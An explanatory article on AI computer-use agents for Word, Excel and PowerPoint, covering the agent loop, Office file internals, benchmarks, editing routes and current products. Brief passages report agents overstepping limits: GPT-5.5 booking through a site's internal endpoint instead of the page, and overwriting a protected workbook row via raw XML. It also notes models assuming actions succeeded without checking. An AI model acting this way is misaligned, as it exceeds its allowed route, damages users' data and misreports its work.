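# Computer-use agents for Word, Excel and PowerPoint: what they can do, how they are tested and where they fail

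## What is a computer-use agent for office software?

A computer-use agent is an AI model, run in a loop, that carries out tasks in ordinary software. A person gives it an instruction in plain language, such as "add page numbers to this report", and the agent does the work in the programs the person would have used. For office work, these are mainly Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and alternatives such as LibreOffice and WPS. The agent opens a budget and corrects a wrong total itself, rather than just explaining the error as a chatbot can, so its work is judged by the edited file.

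The term "computer-use agent" has widened since it came into use. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of how efficiently such agents work, described them as systems that control a computer much as a person does, usually with simulated key presses and mouse actions. They work through the graphical user interface (GUI), which is the windows, menus and buttons on the screen. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, also counted agents that type commands and read text output instead of looking at a screen. Both kinds repeatedly perceive the state of the computer, choose an action and observe its effect. Many current agents switch between clicking and code within one task.

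### The loop on a small Word task

Suppose a ten-page report has the sections Background, Methods, Results and Discussion, and a table of contents on its first page. Near the end, a colleague has typed the word "Limitations" as ordinary text. The instruction to the agent is to make "Limitations" a heading like the others and to update the table of contents. An agent that works through the screen might proceed like this:

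1. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot of the Word window, which shows only page one. The model reasons that it must find the word, and returns a short list of actions: open the search box, type "Limitations", take a new screenshot.
2. The new screenshot shows the line in body text. To learn which style the other headings have, the model clicks on "Discussion", and Word's ribbon highlights the style Heading 1.
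3. The model clicks on the "Limitations" line and then on Heading 1. The next screenshot shows the line large and coloured, like the other headings.
4. Back on the first page, the model tells Word to update the table of contents and checks that "Limitations" now appears there with a page number.
5. The model saves the file and sends the user a closing message. The message contains no further action, so the loop ends.

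A step is one turn of this loop, in which the agent observes and then acts, sometimes with several actions at once. A trajectory is the full record of observations and actions on one task. An agent that works on the file directly follows the same loop. It prints the document's contents as text, runs a short script that changes one paragraph, then prints the paragraph again to see the result.

The model operates Word through a harness, a program that gives the model tools, runs its actions and returns the results. Word receives ordinary clicks and key presses and has no part in the agent's decisions. *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists 17 actions that the model can request, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a given pixel, typing text and zooming in on small print. The developer's harness carries out each request on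 a desktop that the developer controls, and sends back an image or a line of text. If the model requests several actions in one turn, the harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. For example, text typed after a failed click could land anywhere in the document. The harness also limits the number of turns so that a stuck agent does not keep running up costs.

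*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the agent as the model and the harness together, with files and applications as the workspace in which it acts. A test score therefore measures the combination of model and harness. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a Microsoft Research paper that tested AI systems on a Chinese office-skills exam, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 36.6% of the points with a single attempt at writing code, and 53.0% in a better-equipped harness that let it run the code, read the errors and try again.

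Xu and colleagues also distinguish four things that are easy to confuse when an agent reports success. An attempted action is one the agent has issued, and an accepted call is one the interface has acknowledged. A committed effect appears in the target itself, and a verified effect has also passed a check against the requirement. In the Word task, the harness may report that the click on Heading 1 succeeded even though the cursor was in the wrong paragraph. The interface accepted the call, but the intended heading is still body text. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot and assess the outcome after each step.

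### What is inside an Office file

Files ending in .docx, .xlsx and .pptx share a format named Office Open XML. Each is a ZIP archive that holds a set of structured text files, and anyone can rename a copy to .zip and look inside. In a Word file with styles, one of these text files contains the paragraphs and another defines the styles, as Microsoft's *WordprocessingML document with styles (LINQ to XML)* explains. A paragraph with a style other than the default carries a tag with the style's name. Slightly simplified, the correct "Limitations" heading looks like this:

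```
<w:p>
  <w:pPr><w:pStyle w:val="Heading1"/></w:pPr>
  <w:r><w:t>Limitations</w:t></w:r>
</w:p>
```

A person who selects the line and makes it large and bold by hand produces something else:

```
<w:p>
  <w:r>
    <w:rPr><w:b/><w:sz w:val="32"/></w:rPr>
    <w:t>Limitations</w:t>
  </w:r>
</w:p>
```

Here `w:b` means bold, and `w:sz` gives the size in half-points, so 32 is 16-point type. The two versions can look identical on the page, but only the one with the `Heading1` tag is a heading. Word relies on styles to build a table of contents and cross-references. Screen readers, the programs that read documents aloud to blind users, do not announce bold text, according to Monroe Community College's *Headings, Lists, and Spacing*. If an agent doing the task above only made "Limitations" bold and larger, it would still be missing from the table of contents after an update.

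In an Excel file, a cell with a formula normally holds both the formula and the result from the last time a program calculated it. Microsoft's *Working with Formulas* gives an example in which cells A1 to A5 contain the numbers 1 to 5, and cell A6 contains `SUM(A1:A5)` with the stored value 15. If an agent adds up the numbers itself and types 15 into A6, the sheet looks the same. If A1 later changes to 10, the formula gives 24, but the typed number stays at 15. Even with the formula in place, a script that changes A1 without recalculating leaves the old 15 in the file, and a program that reads only stored values will get the wrong total.

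A PowerPoint file links its slides to layouts, slide masters and a theme. Microsoft's *Structure of a PresentationML Document* lists all three among the minimum elements of a valid presentation. Masters and layouts set the position and look of titles across the deck. A title in a text box that isn't linked to the layout can match the titles on other slides but not update with them when someone changes the master.

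Reading the file is not enough either, since text that overflows its box may be obvious only in a picture of the slide. The AI grader in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, therefore converts pages to images for questions about visible content, and uses scripts to read the file for questions about heading styles or the exact text of a formula.

### How a benchmark scores an agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of agents, defines a task as *x* = (*E*, *s*⁰, *p*, *V*), where *E* is an environment, *s*⁰ is its starting state, *p* is an instruction and *V* is a verification function, or checker, that judges the outcome. One task in OSWorld, a widely used set of 361 tasks on Linux machines, starts with a presentation open in LibreOffice, and the agent must duplicate the last two slides. Epoch AI, a research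 group that reviewed the benchmark, notes that the checker examines only the final state of the machine, so the agent can use any method to reach it. Checkers for office work can be very detailed. A typical task in OfficeEval, the benchmark in *Mind the Gap*, has 20 to 70 scoring criteria. One criterion awards 0.8 points out of 100 if a specific phrase in a Word document is in the right font.

An agent's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same tasks under the same checker. On OSWorld the human baseline was 72%, and Epoch AI suspects that people failed the other 28% because of a mix of ambiguous instructions, weak motivation and faulty tasks. For *WordInferBench*, a benchmark of Word formatting, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) had nine people edit documents by hand and scored their files with the checker used for agents. The people passed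 42.5% of the tasks, although they got 76.9% of the required formatting attributes right. An agent that passes 60% of tasks would therefore be below the human baseline on OSWorld but above it on WordInferBench.

The two human figures from WordInferBench differ because they are calculated from the same checks in different ways. Strict completion, which some papers call binary completion, is the share of tasks in which every check passes. Partial score is the average credit per task, including credit for tasks that were only partly completed. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks like the "Limitations" one, each with three equally weighted checks: the line has the style Heading 1, the table of contents lists it, and the rest of the text is unchanged.

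| What the agent did | Heading style | Contents entry | Rest unchanged | Credit | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied the style, updated the contents | pass | pass | pass | 100% | yes |
| Applied the style, forgot the contents | pass | fail | pass | 67% | no |
| Made the line bold, updated the contents | fail | fail | pass | 33% | no |
| Closed the file without touching it | fail | fail | pass | 33% | no |

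Strict completion is 25% and the partial score is 58%. The last row shows a weakness of partial scores, because an agent that does nothing earns a third of the credit when the document meets one of the checks from the start. Ding and colleagues avoid this by counting only the attributes that need to change and testing separately whether the agent altered anything else.

Strict completion hides partial progress, which is a bigger problem on longer tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld whose median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, adds partial credit because a pass-or-fail score gives the same zero to an agent that made no progress and to one that missed a final verification step. Its tasks average about 27 checks. If an agent passed each check with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it would pass all 27 only about 25% of the time (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). Real checks are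 not independent, since one early mistake can spoil several later results, but the calculation shows why the gap between the two scores tends to widen as tasks get longer. A file that is 90% right is useful to someone who plans to review and finish it, but someone who will send it out unread needs strict completion.

### From macros to general agents

Automated office work is much older than AI agents. Macros are small programs that run inside Office, usually written in Microsoft's VBA language. Word files that contain macros use the extension .docm and store them in the same package as the text, according to the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats*. A macro repeats steps recorded or written in advance. It suits a monthly report that always has the same layout, but it can fail or do damage when the layout changes.

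Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public beta of computer use on 22 October and described the feature as "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Developers had previously built special tools to suit their models, but Anthropic trained this model to use software made for people. The model worked from screenshots and counted pixels to place the cursor. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compared its view of the screen to a flipbook, since it saw separate pictures and could miss a notification that appeared briefly between them.

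Later agents combined clicking with code. *OSWORLD 2.0* cites Claude Cowork, OpenAI Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as systems that browse the web, manage files, write and run programs and operate desktop applications. Epoch AI saw some models download Python packages for handling spreadsheets even when their harness offered no tool for running code.

### Why office documents are a hard test

An instruction about a document often allows more than one reasonable result. One OSWorld task tells the agent to align the first text box to the right on one slide, to the centre on another and to the left on a third. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box belongs to a group of boxes. Two reviewers at Epoch AI disagreed about whether the wording was hopelessly ambiguous. The checker's designers meant the agent to align the text inside the top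 box.

Designers must also choose which internal structures to accept. Ding and colleagues check the value Word finally applies for each property, so formatting from a style and formatting by hand count the same. This is fair to agents that use different methods, but it also gives credit to hand-formatted text on properties where a careful editor would have wanted the style.

Much of a file's structure is not visible on screen. A screenshot of a page does not show which bold lines are headings, and Excel normally shows the results of formulas, displaying the formula itself only for the selected cell. An agent that works from the screen can therefore miss a problem in a formula unless it has a reason to select that cell.

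Mistakes also seldom trigger a warning. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* treats a terminal command's exit code, which signals success or failure, as cleaner feedback than a screenshot. But when a script edits a document, the exit code shows only whether the script ran without error. The coding agents in *Mind the Gap* wrote code that ran without error 98–99% of the time and still lost many points, because the code often performed the wrong Office operation. A human reader may not catch such errors either. For example, the typed 15 in cell A6 is the correct total when the agent delivers the sheet. If somebody corrects a figure in the column months later, the total will be wrong, but they may assume it has updated.

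## How does an agent change a document, by screen or by code?

An agent can change a Word report by getting Word to make the change, through clicks or commands, or by rewriting the .docx file while Word is closed. The choice matters because some of an Office document's content is worked out by the program that opens it. Word sets the page breaks, and Excel calculates the formulas. An agent that edits only the file won't have page numbers or new totals until a program calculates them.

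| Route | What the agent receives | What it sends | Must Office be running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and keyboard | Screenshots | Clicks at pixel positions, key presses | Yes |
| Accessibility tree | A text list of the controls on screen | Clicks on a control from the list | Yes |
| File library | Whatever text a script prints | A short script, usually in Python | No |
| Direct XML editing | The raw text inside the file | Changed XML | No |
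| COM or add-in interface | Properties of the open document | Commands to the program | Yes |
| Command-line tool | Text, structured data or page images | One-line commands | Usually not |

The earlier task of making "Limitations" a heading and updating the table of contents comes out differently on each route.

### Clicking in Word

An agent that works from screenshots has to turn "the Heading 1 button" into a pair of pixel coordinates, a skill that researchers call grounding. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, the models other than Claude clicked by calling a Python library that moves the mouse, as in `pyautogui.click(846, 122)`. Harnesses often shrink the screenshot before the model sees it. If a 2560 × 1440 screen reaches the model at half its width and height and the model places the button at (423, 61), the harness doubles both numbers to get (846, 122). An error of six pixels in the small image becomes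 twelve on the screen, enough to miss a small toolbar icon.

After applying the heading style, the agent right-clicks the table of contents and chooses Update Field, which opens a dialog box. Microsoft tells users to select "Update page numbers only" to correct wrong page numbers, but here that option would keep the old entries and leave out "Limitations", so the agent has to update the entire table.

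Every click also relies on a screenshot that may be out of date. Applying the Heading 1 style makes a line taller and can push the text below it down the page, so a second click planned from the same screenshot may land in the wrong paragraph. *OSWORLD 2.0* has an extreme case, a hotel-booking site with a pop-up that drifts around the screen. By the time an agent had located the Close button and clicked, it had moved, and more reasoning only lengthened the delay. According to Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), GPT-5.5 made the booking by finding the internal address to which the site sends reservations and posting one there, without using the page.

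Knowing where a command is often is not enough for an agent to complete a task by screen. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, examined 80 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 to operate desktop programs by screen. The main problem was finding the right control in 39% of them and the sequence of operations in 61%, for example skipping a confirmation or stopping early. The researchers then rewrote the instructions for 176 tasks to spell out menu paths and the order of actions. The average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but the share of tasks passed rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%.

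The accessibility tree removes some of the guesswork. It is the text description of the screen that operating systems provide for screen readers, and a simplified line from it might look like this:

```
button "Heading 1"   position (809, 96)   size 74 x 52   enabled
```

The agent can click the centre of that rectangle without estimating its position from a picture. However, the tree depends on the labels that the program's developers supplied, so a chart may appear as one unnamed object. The tree for a full Excel window can also be very long, yet it leaves out much of what a person would notice at a glance. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of how developers train such agents, lists colour-coded warnings, disabled buttons and spatial layout among the signals that help GUI agents recover from errors. The tree usually records that a button is disabled, but a model that reads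 only the tree can't detect that a heading overlaps a picture.

### Rewriting the file

Python libraries for Office files let an agent skip the screen. The usual ones are python-docx for Word, openpyxl for Excel and python-pptx for PowerPoint. With python-docx, the heading takes a few lines:

```python
from docx import Document

doc = Document("report.docx")
for p in doc.paragraphs:
    if p.text.strip() == "Limitations":
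        p.style = "Heading 1"
doc.save("report.docx")
```

This produces a real heading, with the same tag that Word would write. The table of contents is harder, because python-docx has no layout engine and cannot determine which page a heading is on. imprint, a report generator built on python-docx, leaves the table empty, and the user has to right-click it and select "Update Table". In an existing report the problem is easier to miss, because the old table is still there and looks fine but doesn't include "Limitations".

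An agent can get further by editing the Office Open XML directly. Word stores the table as a field, which is an instruction together with its last result:

```
<w:r><w:fldChar w:fldCharType="begin" w:dirty="true"/></w:r>
<w:r><w:instrText> TOC \o "1-3" \h </w:instrText></w:r>
<w:r><w:fldChar w:fldCharType="separate"/></w:r>
   ... the entries as Word last built them ...
<w:r><w:fldChar w:fldCharType="end"/></w:r>
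```

The switch `\o "1-3"` collects headings of levels 1 to 3, and `\h` turns the entries into links; wordhowtos' *Generating Table of Contents in Word* lists the other switches. Adding `w:dirty="true"` tells Word to recompute the field, according to UniDoc, which makes a document library for the Go programming language. The agent can set this flag and leave the rest to Word, but until someone opens the file in Word, any program that reads it will still get the old entries. The agent could also write the new entry itself. As docwow's *Table of Contents* explains, each entry is a paragraph with its own style, and it typically links to a bookmark on the heading. The agent would have to create all of that and guess the page number.

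Editing raw XML causes other problems. Word sometimes splits text across separate tags for no visible reason, so the file may store "Limitations" as "Limita" and "tions", and a plain search for the whole word finds nothing. (The python-docx script above joins the pieces before it compares them.) There are also few safeguards against a bad edit. In a purchase-order task in *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 edited a workbook's XML and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases as new rows. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the visible interface and kept the workbook's structure intact, but it missed an approval that had arrived by chat.

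In Excel files, the main problem is recalculation. The openpyxl manual's page on formulas, openpyxl's *Simple Formualae*, states plainly that the library never evaluates them. Take the earlier sheet with a sum in A6:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

wb = load_workbook("budget.xlsx")
wb.active["A1"] = 10
wb.save("budget.xlsx")
```

openpyxl saves the formula in A6 without a stored result. Until Excel recalculates the file, other programs may read the cell as empty, as a user reported in the openpyxl issue *Formulas are becoming blank*. openpyxl's *Simple usage* describes a `data_only` option that loads stored results instead of formulas. An agent can use it to check a total, but saving that workbook afterwards would lose the formulas. It is safer to save the edit, have LibreOffice recalculate a copy in the background, and read the totals from that copy.

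Libraries also lack features, with different consequences. openpyxl builds its own model of the workbook and writes a new file from it, so anything the model doesn't cover can disappear. In openpyxl's *Shapes and Text in shape getting lost when saving*, a user describes losing shapes, and the text inside them, just by opening and saving a workbook. An agent told to correct one number could delete a page of annotations this way without any error message. python-docx and python-pptx change the original XML in place, so content they don't support usually survives, but the agent has no ready-made command for editing it. For instance, python-pptx has long lacked a method for duplicating a slide, which is all the OSWorld presentation task described earlier requires.

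### Sending commands to Office

COM automation avoids the layout problem because Word does the work. This script completes the whole task on a Windows machine:

```python
import win32com.client

word = win32com.client.Dispatch("Word.Application")
doc = word.Documents.Open(r"C:\work\report.docx")
for p in doc.Paragraphs:
    if p.Range.Text.strip() == "Limitations":
        p.Style = "Heading 1"
doc.TablesOfContents(1).Update()
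doc.Save()
```

The `Update()` line uses Word's own layout engine to rebuild the entries and page numbers in the table of contents. UniDoc's library cannot fill in the table itself, so its manual shows how to use the same interface to have Word open the file, fill in the table and save over the original.

This route needs Windows and an installed copy of Office, so it can't run on the Linux machines that many benchmarks use. If Word opens a dialog box in a window that nobody can see, the script may wait forever. Many options are also set by number, and a wrong number can do the wrong thing without causing an error. When a script saves a file, for example, format 12 means a Word document and 17 means a PDF.

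Office add-ins offer a similar interface in JavaScript. An add-in runs in a pane beside the document and can also work on a Mac or in a browser, where COM is unavailable. The user has to install it and open the document, and the available commands depend on the version of Office.

### Command-line tools and skills

Some developers now write Office tools specifically for agents. iOfficeAI's *OfficeCLI*, an open-source program, reads and edits all three file types without Office. The "Limitations" task would look roughly like this:

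```
officecli query report.docx "paragraph:contains(Limitations)"
officecli set report.docx '/body/p[41]' --prop style=Heading1
officecli refresh report.docx
```

The first command returns the paragraph's address, the second changes its style and the third recalculates the page numbers in the table of contents. On Windows, `refresh` can use Word. On other systems it uses a substitute layout, so the page numbers may differ from Word's. According to its makers, the tool also evaluates more than 150 Excel functions as it writes them and turns pages into images, so that an agent can spot overflowing text and fix it. When a command fails, the tool returns an explanation the agent can act on, such as "Slide 50 not found (total: 8)". The agent can work directly with the raw XML for anything the simple commands don't cover.

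Addresses such as `p[41]` can become outdated, as pixel coordinates can. If the agent inserts a paragraph near the top, the old paragraph 41 becomes 42, and the next command that uses `p[41]` changes the wrong text. The instructions for OfficeCLI in the skill registry Tessl therefore recommend permanent element IDs for multi-step work.

Such instructions are an example of a skill, a written guide that a harness gives the model when a task needs it. The Word skill from Nous Research, an AI developer, lists when to use it and states that it cannot render documents, so making a PDF requires LibreOffice. Skills can also prevent false alarms. An OfficeCLI skill on the site skills.sh notes that a LibreOffice preview may show a page-number field as just "Page" even though Word will display the number. Without that note, an agent checking its work might try to fix a footer that was already correct.

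### Which routes models choose

The agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* had both a screen and a terminal, and they used both heavily. Clicks made up 27.4% of all actions and terminal commands 24.7%, followed by keyboard shortcuts (14.0%) and waiting (13.9%). The mix varied by model. GPT-5.5 used 78% of its action budget for code, API or file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 used about 37% for these and about 37% for the GUI.

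The paper also assigns each task a single main strategy. By this count, GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code in 71% of tasks. Opus relied mainly on code in 14% and on the GUI in 27%, and deliberately combined them in 47%, so its even split reflects a lot of mixing within tasks. GPT-5.5 itself produced these strategy labels, and people then checked them.

*OSWORLD 2.0* also reports that more switching between styles was associated with more scores of zero. MiniMax M3 had the highest rate of "churn" (searches, retries and changes of strategy that never settled into a working method), at 24%, and it scored zero on 45% of tasks. The paper gives zero rates of 19% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Opus, although the outcome counts in its appendix imply only about 6% and 3%. MiniMax does worst on either set of figures. The pattern doesn't hold among the stronger models, since the appendix gives Opus more churn than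 Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fewer zeros. These figures come from one run per model and don't show that switching causes failure. A weak model may switch more because it is failing.

Steelman Labs, a start-up building its own screen-control model, argues that agents turn to code because they are bad at clicking. *OSWORLD 2.0* offers some support for this, as annotators found trouble with reading or locating things on screen in 46% of Opus's runs. But the argument fits a booking website better than a Word report. With a report, the file is what the user wants, and editing it directly may be the better method.

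### The routes compared

Zhou and colleagues ran the most tightly matched comparison, with 440 tasks in 18 programs. Agents on both routes got the same instructions and starting files, and the same checkers graded their work. The command-line agents had to use a fixed set of skills and could not edit files directly. The table shows strict completion for the best agent on each route. The numbers of office tasks are calculated from the published percentages.

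| Program | Tasks | Screen | Command line | Command line, repaired skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Writer | 39 | 54% | 64% | 56% |
| LibreOffice Calc | 36 | 64% | 47% | 42% |
| LibreOffice Impress | 32 | 78% | 47% | 66% |
| All 18 programs | 440 | 59% | 48% | 69% |

The original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. For the last column, Zhou and colleagues had a model repair the skills with access to the checkers, so 69% is an upper limit that an ordinary user shouldn't expect to reach. Missing commands evidently explain much of the overall gap, but not the result in Calc, where the repaired skills solved two fewer tasks than the originals. With so few tasks, that drop may be chance.

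Because the study banned direct file edits, its result reflects one toolkit more than code in general. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with skills, shell commands and Python scripts on 343 tasks suited to both routes. The model passed 67.2% of them, still fewer than the GUI agents, but took 141 seconds per task, compared with 622 when it worked by screen. The two results are not independent, because Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks from OpenComputer.

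The results are very different on longer office tasks. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues at Baidu, 2026) tested one model, Kimi K2.6, with code, with the screen and with both. It used the office tasks from OSWorld, which take a person a few minutes, and 100 new tasks that take a person 2.3 hours on average. Scores are out of 100 and are comparable only within a column.

| Actions allowed | Short OSWorld office tasks | Long office tasks |
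|---|---|---|
| Screen and code | 77.6 | 13.8 |
| Screen only | 68.9 | 0.8 |
| Code only | 55.6 | 14.4 |

On the long tasks, even the best human attempts averaged only 27.8, partly because a file that fails any basic usability check scores zero. The screen-only agent failed almost completely, which the Baidu team attributes to ambiguous targets and to small errors that accumulate over long chains of clicks. The difference between using code alone and combining it with the screen is too small to show which is better.

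A second study also found that combining the screen with the command line helps on short tasks. *CUA-Universe* (2026) tested its own model on 244 single-application OSWorld tasks, both by screen alone and with command-line access added. With that access, the model solved a net 41 more tasks, a gain of about 17 percentage points.

*OSWORLD 2.0* describes an agent that used both the screen and code to file an expense claim. The agent clicked through a policy document, an inbox, a bank account and a claims form. At step 274 it switched to the terminal and used python-docx to build three Word attachments from screenshots of the evidence. It then went back to the form and submitted the claim at step 492. It earned 76% of the credit and lost some of the rest because images were missing from the attachments.

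## Which agents work in Word, Excel and PowerPoint today?

Most people who use an agent on Office files choose a product whose maker has already decided whether it uses Word's own commands, edits files with code or clicks on the screen. The main makers in early December 2026 are Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Their products overlap because Microsoft's Copilot can run on models from the other two.

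| Product | How it changes a document | Where it runs | Files it can reach | What needs approval | How to reverse a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Excel | Excel's built-in features | Inside Excel | The open workbook; data from other workbooks | Nothing in edit mode; the plan in plan mode | Undo, or an earlier version |
| Copilot in Word | Word's styles and features | Inside Word | The open document; other files as sources | Some edits to shared documents | Undo, or an earlier version |
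| Copilot in PowerPoint | Direct edits to slides | Inside PowerPoint | The open presentation; linked files as sources | Edits apply directly | An earlier version |
| Copilot Cowork | Skills for each file type | Microsoft's cloud | OneDrive, SharePoint, attached files | Sensitive actions, such as sending email | An earlier version |
| Claude Cowork | Mainly code | The user's computer | Folders the user opens to it | Each action, or none, depending on the mode | A backup copy |
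| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | Code and the screen | The user's computer or OpenAI's cloud | Files in its workspace | Consequential decisions | A backup copy |

### Copilot inside the applications

Microsoft released multi-step editing for Copilot in all three applications in April. *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026) says that when Copilot first came out, models were too weak to command the applications, so it could answer questions about a document but edited it poorly. As evidence of improvement, Microsoft reports that the rate of thumbs-up ratings rose over a month by 65% in Excel, 25% in PowerPoint and 21% in Word. Microsoft doesn't give the starting rates, so the Excel figure could mean a rise from 20% to 33% or from 50% to 82.5%. The ratings also don't show whether the formulas were right.

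In Excel, Copilot plans the task, changes the workbook and checks whether the result matches the request. The user can watch the changes appear and press Stop at any point. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* says that Copilot uses Excel's own formulas, tables, charts and PivotTables, so the results stay editable. Copilot also avoids the missing totals that openpyxl can leave. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* notes that Copilot can edit only when Excel's calculation setting is automatic.

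Copilot opens in edit mode, which changes the workbook without asking first. In plan mode, the user reviews and confirms a plan before Copilot starts, and in chat mode Copilot changes nothing. Users still need to check the result after confirming a plan, because a plan to "correct the total in A6" would look fine even if Copilot then typed 15 into the cell instead of a formula. Since early November, according to Microsoft's release notes, Copilot's replies have linked to the sheets, ranges and charts it changed, so a user can go straight to A6 to check it.

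Copilot can import data from other workbooks on the user's computer, in OneDrive or in SharePoint. It could once edit only workbooks stored in Microsoft's cloud, but Chris Menard Training's *Excel Copilot Now Works on Local Files (Edit with Copilot)* shows it editing one in the Downloads folder. It still can't work on some files, including those in the Strict variant of Office Open XML and, in desktop Excel, workbooks that someone has checked out in SharePoint.

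Users can undo Copilot's edits or restore an earlier version of the file, but once someone saves the edits, everyone with access to the workbook can see them. Restoring an earlier version rolls back the whole file, so it can also remove corrections that colleagues made after Copilot's edits.

Copilot in Word has an extra safeguard for shared documents. When it edits one using Work IQ, Microsoft's system for finding relevant material in a user's files, emails and meetings, it shows the proposed changes in the chat and waits for the user to confirm them. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* explains that this prevents accidental disclosure to collaborators. Without the preview, a figure from a private email could appear in a report the whole team has open.

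Microsoft gives conflicting information about Copilot's support for tracked changes, which let an editor accept or reject each edit separately. According to the Word support page, Copilot can't turn tracking on or off, or add or modify comments, and a comment may disappear if Copilot edits its paragraph. But in a notice to administrators, Microsoft scheduled support for tracked changes and comments on Windows and Mac for June and early July. The support page is probably out of date, since it also lists access for Personal and Family subscribers as "coming soon", although the April announcement had already included them. Either way, a user can turn on Track Changes before asking for edits, and Word will record what Copilot does.

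*Microsoft Copilot in Word can now track changes and manage comments*, published by The Decoder during the beta, reported that the same update let Copilot insert tables of contents and page-number fields. These features cause trouble for an agent that edits a closed .docx file.

In PowerPoint, Copilot adds and rewrites slides, reorganises sections and applies a company's branding. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in PowerPoint* warns that large or complex presentations may exceed its limits. It also describes ready-made skills that start with one click. One reviews the presentation slide by slide and suggests edits. Another, "Visualize this slide", turns a text-heavy slide into an image, which may look better but can make the text uneditable. Topedia Blog's *Copilot in PowerPoint has been enhanced with a new editing mode* says users can restore an earlier version from the version history if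 the result is wrong.

### The end of the separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents

Until this winter, Microsoft also had three separate agents in the Copilot app, named Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which it is now removing. They are easy to confuse with "Agent Mode", the old name for the editing feature inside Word and Excel. That feature is still available and is now called Edit with Copilot, or just Copilot.

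Microsoft announced its Word, Excel and PowerPoint Agents in November 2025. They became generally available in February 2026, but only to organisations that had enabled Anthropic's models, according to a notice from Microsoft (2025). A user described a document in a chat, and the agent produced a file that opened beside the conversation. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents* describes that view as read-only. The user could ask for broad changes in the chat, but had to open the file in Word, Excel or PowerPoint to change a single cell or sentence.

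The removal should be complete by the end of December. According to Topedia Blog's *Retirement of the Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents in Copilot* (2026), by a Microsoft 365 administrator, files that the agents made are unaffected. Users can still see old conversations but can't continue them, so finishing a half-drafted report means starting a new chat. Copilot Chat, the app's general chat, now creates and edits the documents itself.

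Office in Copilot replaces the read-only view with full Word, Excel and PowerPoint editing inside the Copilot app, and changes made there sync with the ordinary applications. It rolled out in November, according to Microsoft (2026). A user can now ask for a spreadsheet, correct one cell by hand and ask for another change without leaving the app.

### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is for jobs that involve several files and applications, such as preparing a slide deck from last quarter's results and emailing it to the team. It can also run a prompt on a schedule. According to *Cowork Arrives in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a page by the consultancy eGroup, it works in an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud, so it continues after the user turns off the computer.

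Cowork can't open files stored only on the user's computer. Microsoft's *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations* says that it works with OneDrive, SharePoint and other connected cloud services, but can't delete files. It can delete emails, though. Cowork loads one of its built-in skills to work with Office files, and a user can add up to 20 custom skills by saving instructions in a OneDrive folder.

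Cowork needs the user's approval only for important or sensitive actions, such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting, according to the detailed instructions in Microsoft's preview documentation. The same documentation opens with a broader promise that the user approves each action. Cowork labels medium- and high-risk actions, and the user can approve, reject, or choose "Approve & Remember", which applies for the rest of the conversation. These rules don't clearly require Cowork to ask before it rewrites a paragraph in a report.

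Cowork offers a choice of models, and by Microsoft's Ignite conference in mid-November it had added GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) also says that nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 use Cowork. A company can count toward that figure even if only a few of its employees have tried it.

### What Microsoft has released and what it has only announced

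At Ignite, Microsoft presented many features that most customers can't use yet. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) divided the 59 announcements into 215 features and found that 76 were generally available, while 109 were previews or limited to Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. Two-thirds of the generally available features were for cloud customers and developers.

For office documents, the position in early December is as follows:

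| Product or feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Multi-step editing in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Released in April |
| Office in Copilot | Released in November |
| Copilot Cowork for work accounts | Released |
| Copilot Cowork for personal accounts | Preview |
| Cowork dividing a task among several models | Frontier only |
| Autopilot | Frontier only |
| Copilot Code | Due in December |
| Separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents | Removal due by the end of December |

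Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* is the source for the difference between personal and work accounts. Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026) is the source for Autopilot's status and announced the start of its Frontier rollout on 17 November. A subscriber may not have a "released" feature, because licences differ and employers can turn some features off. Office Watch advises readers not to count on a Copilot feature until it appears on their own screen.

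### Claude add-ins and Claude Cowork

Anthropic's add-ins put Claude in a pane beside the open file in Excel, PowerPoint or Word. They use the add-in interface described earlier. In Word, Claude can make its edits as tracked changes.

Claude Cowork is a desktop product that works quite differently from Copilot Cowork, despite the similar name. It runs on the user's computer and can work on ordinary local folders. It can either ask before each action or act without asking. Asking is safer, but a job with fifty small edits would need so many approvals that a user might stop reading them. Files on a laptop may also lack the automatic version history that OneDrive provides, so it makes sense to copy a folder before giving Claude Cowork access to it. Working on local files does not keep their contents private from Anthropic, because the model runs on remote servers and the text it reads has to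 be sent there.

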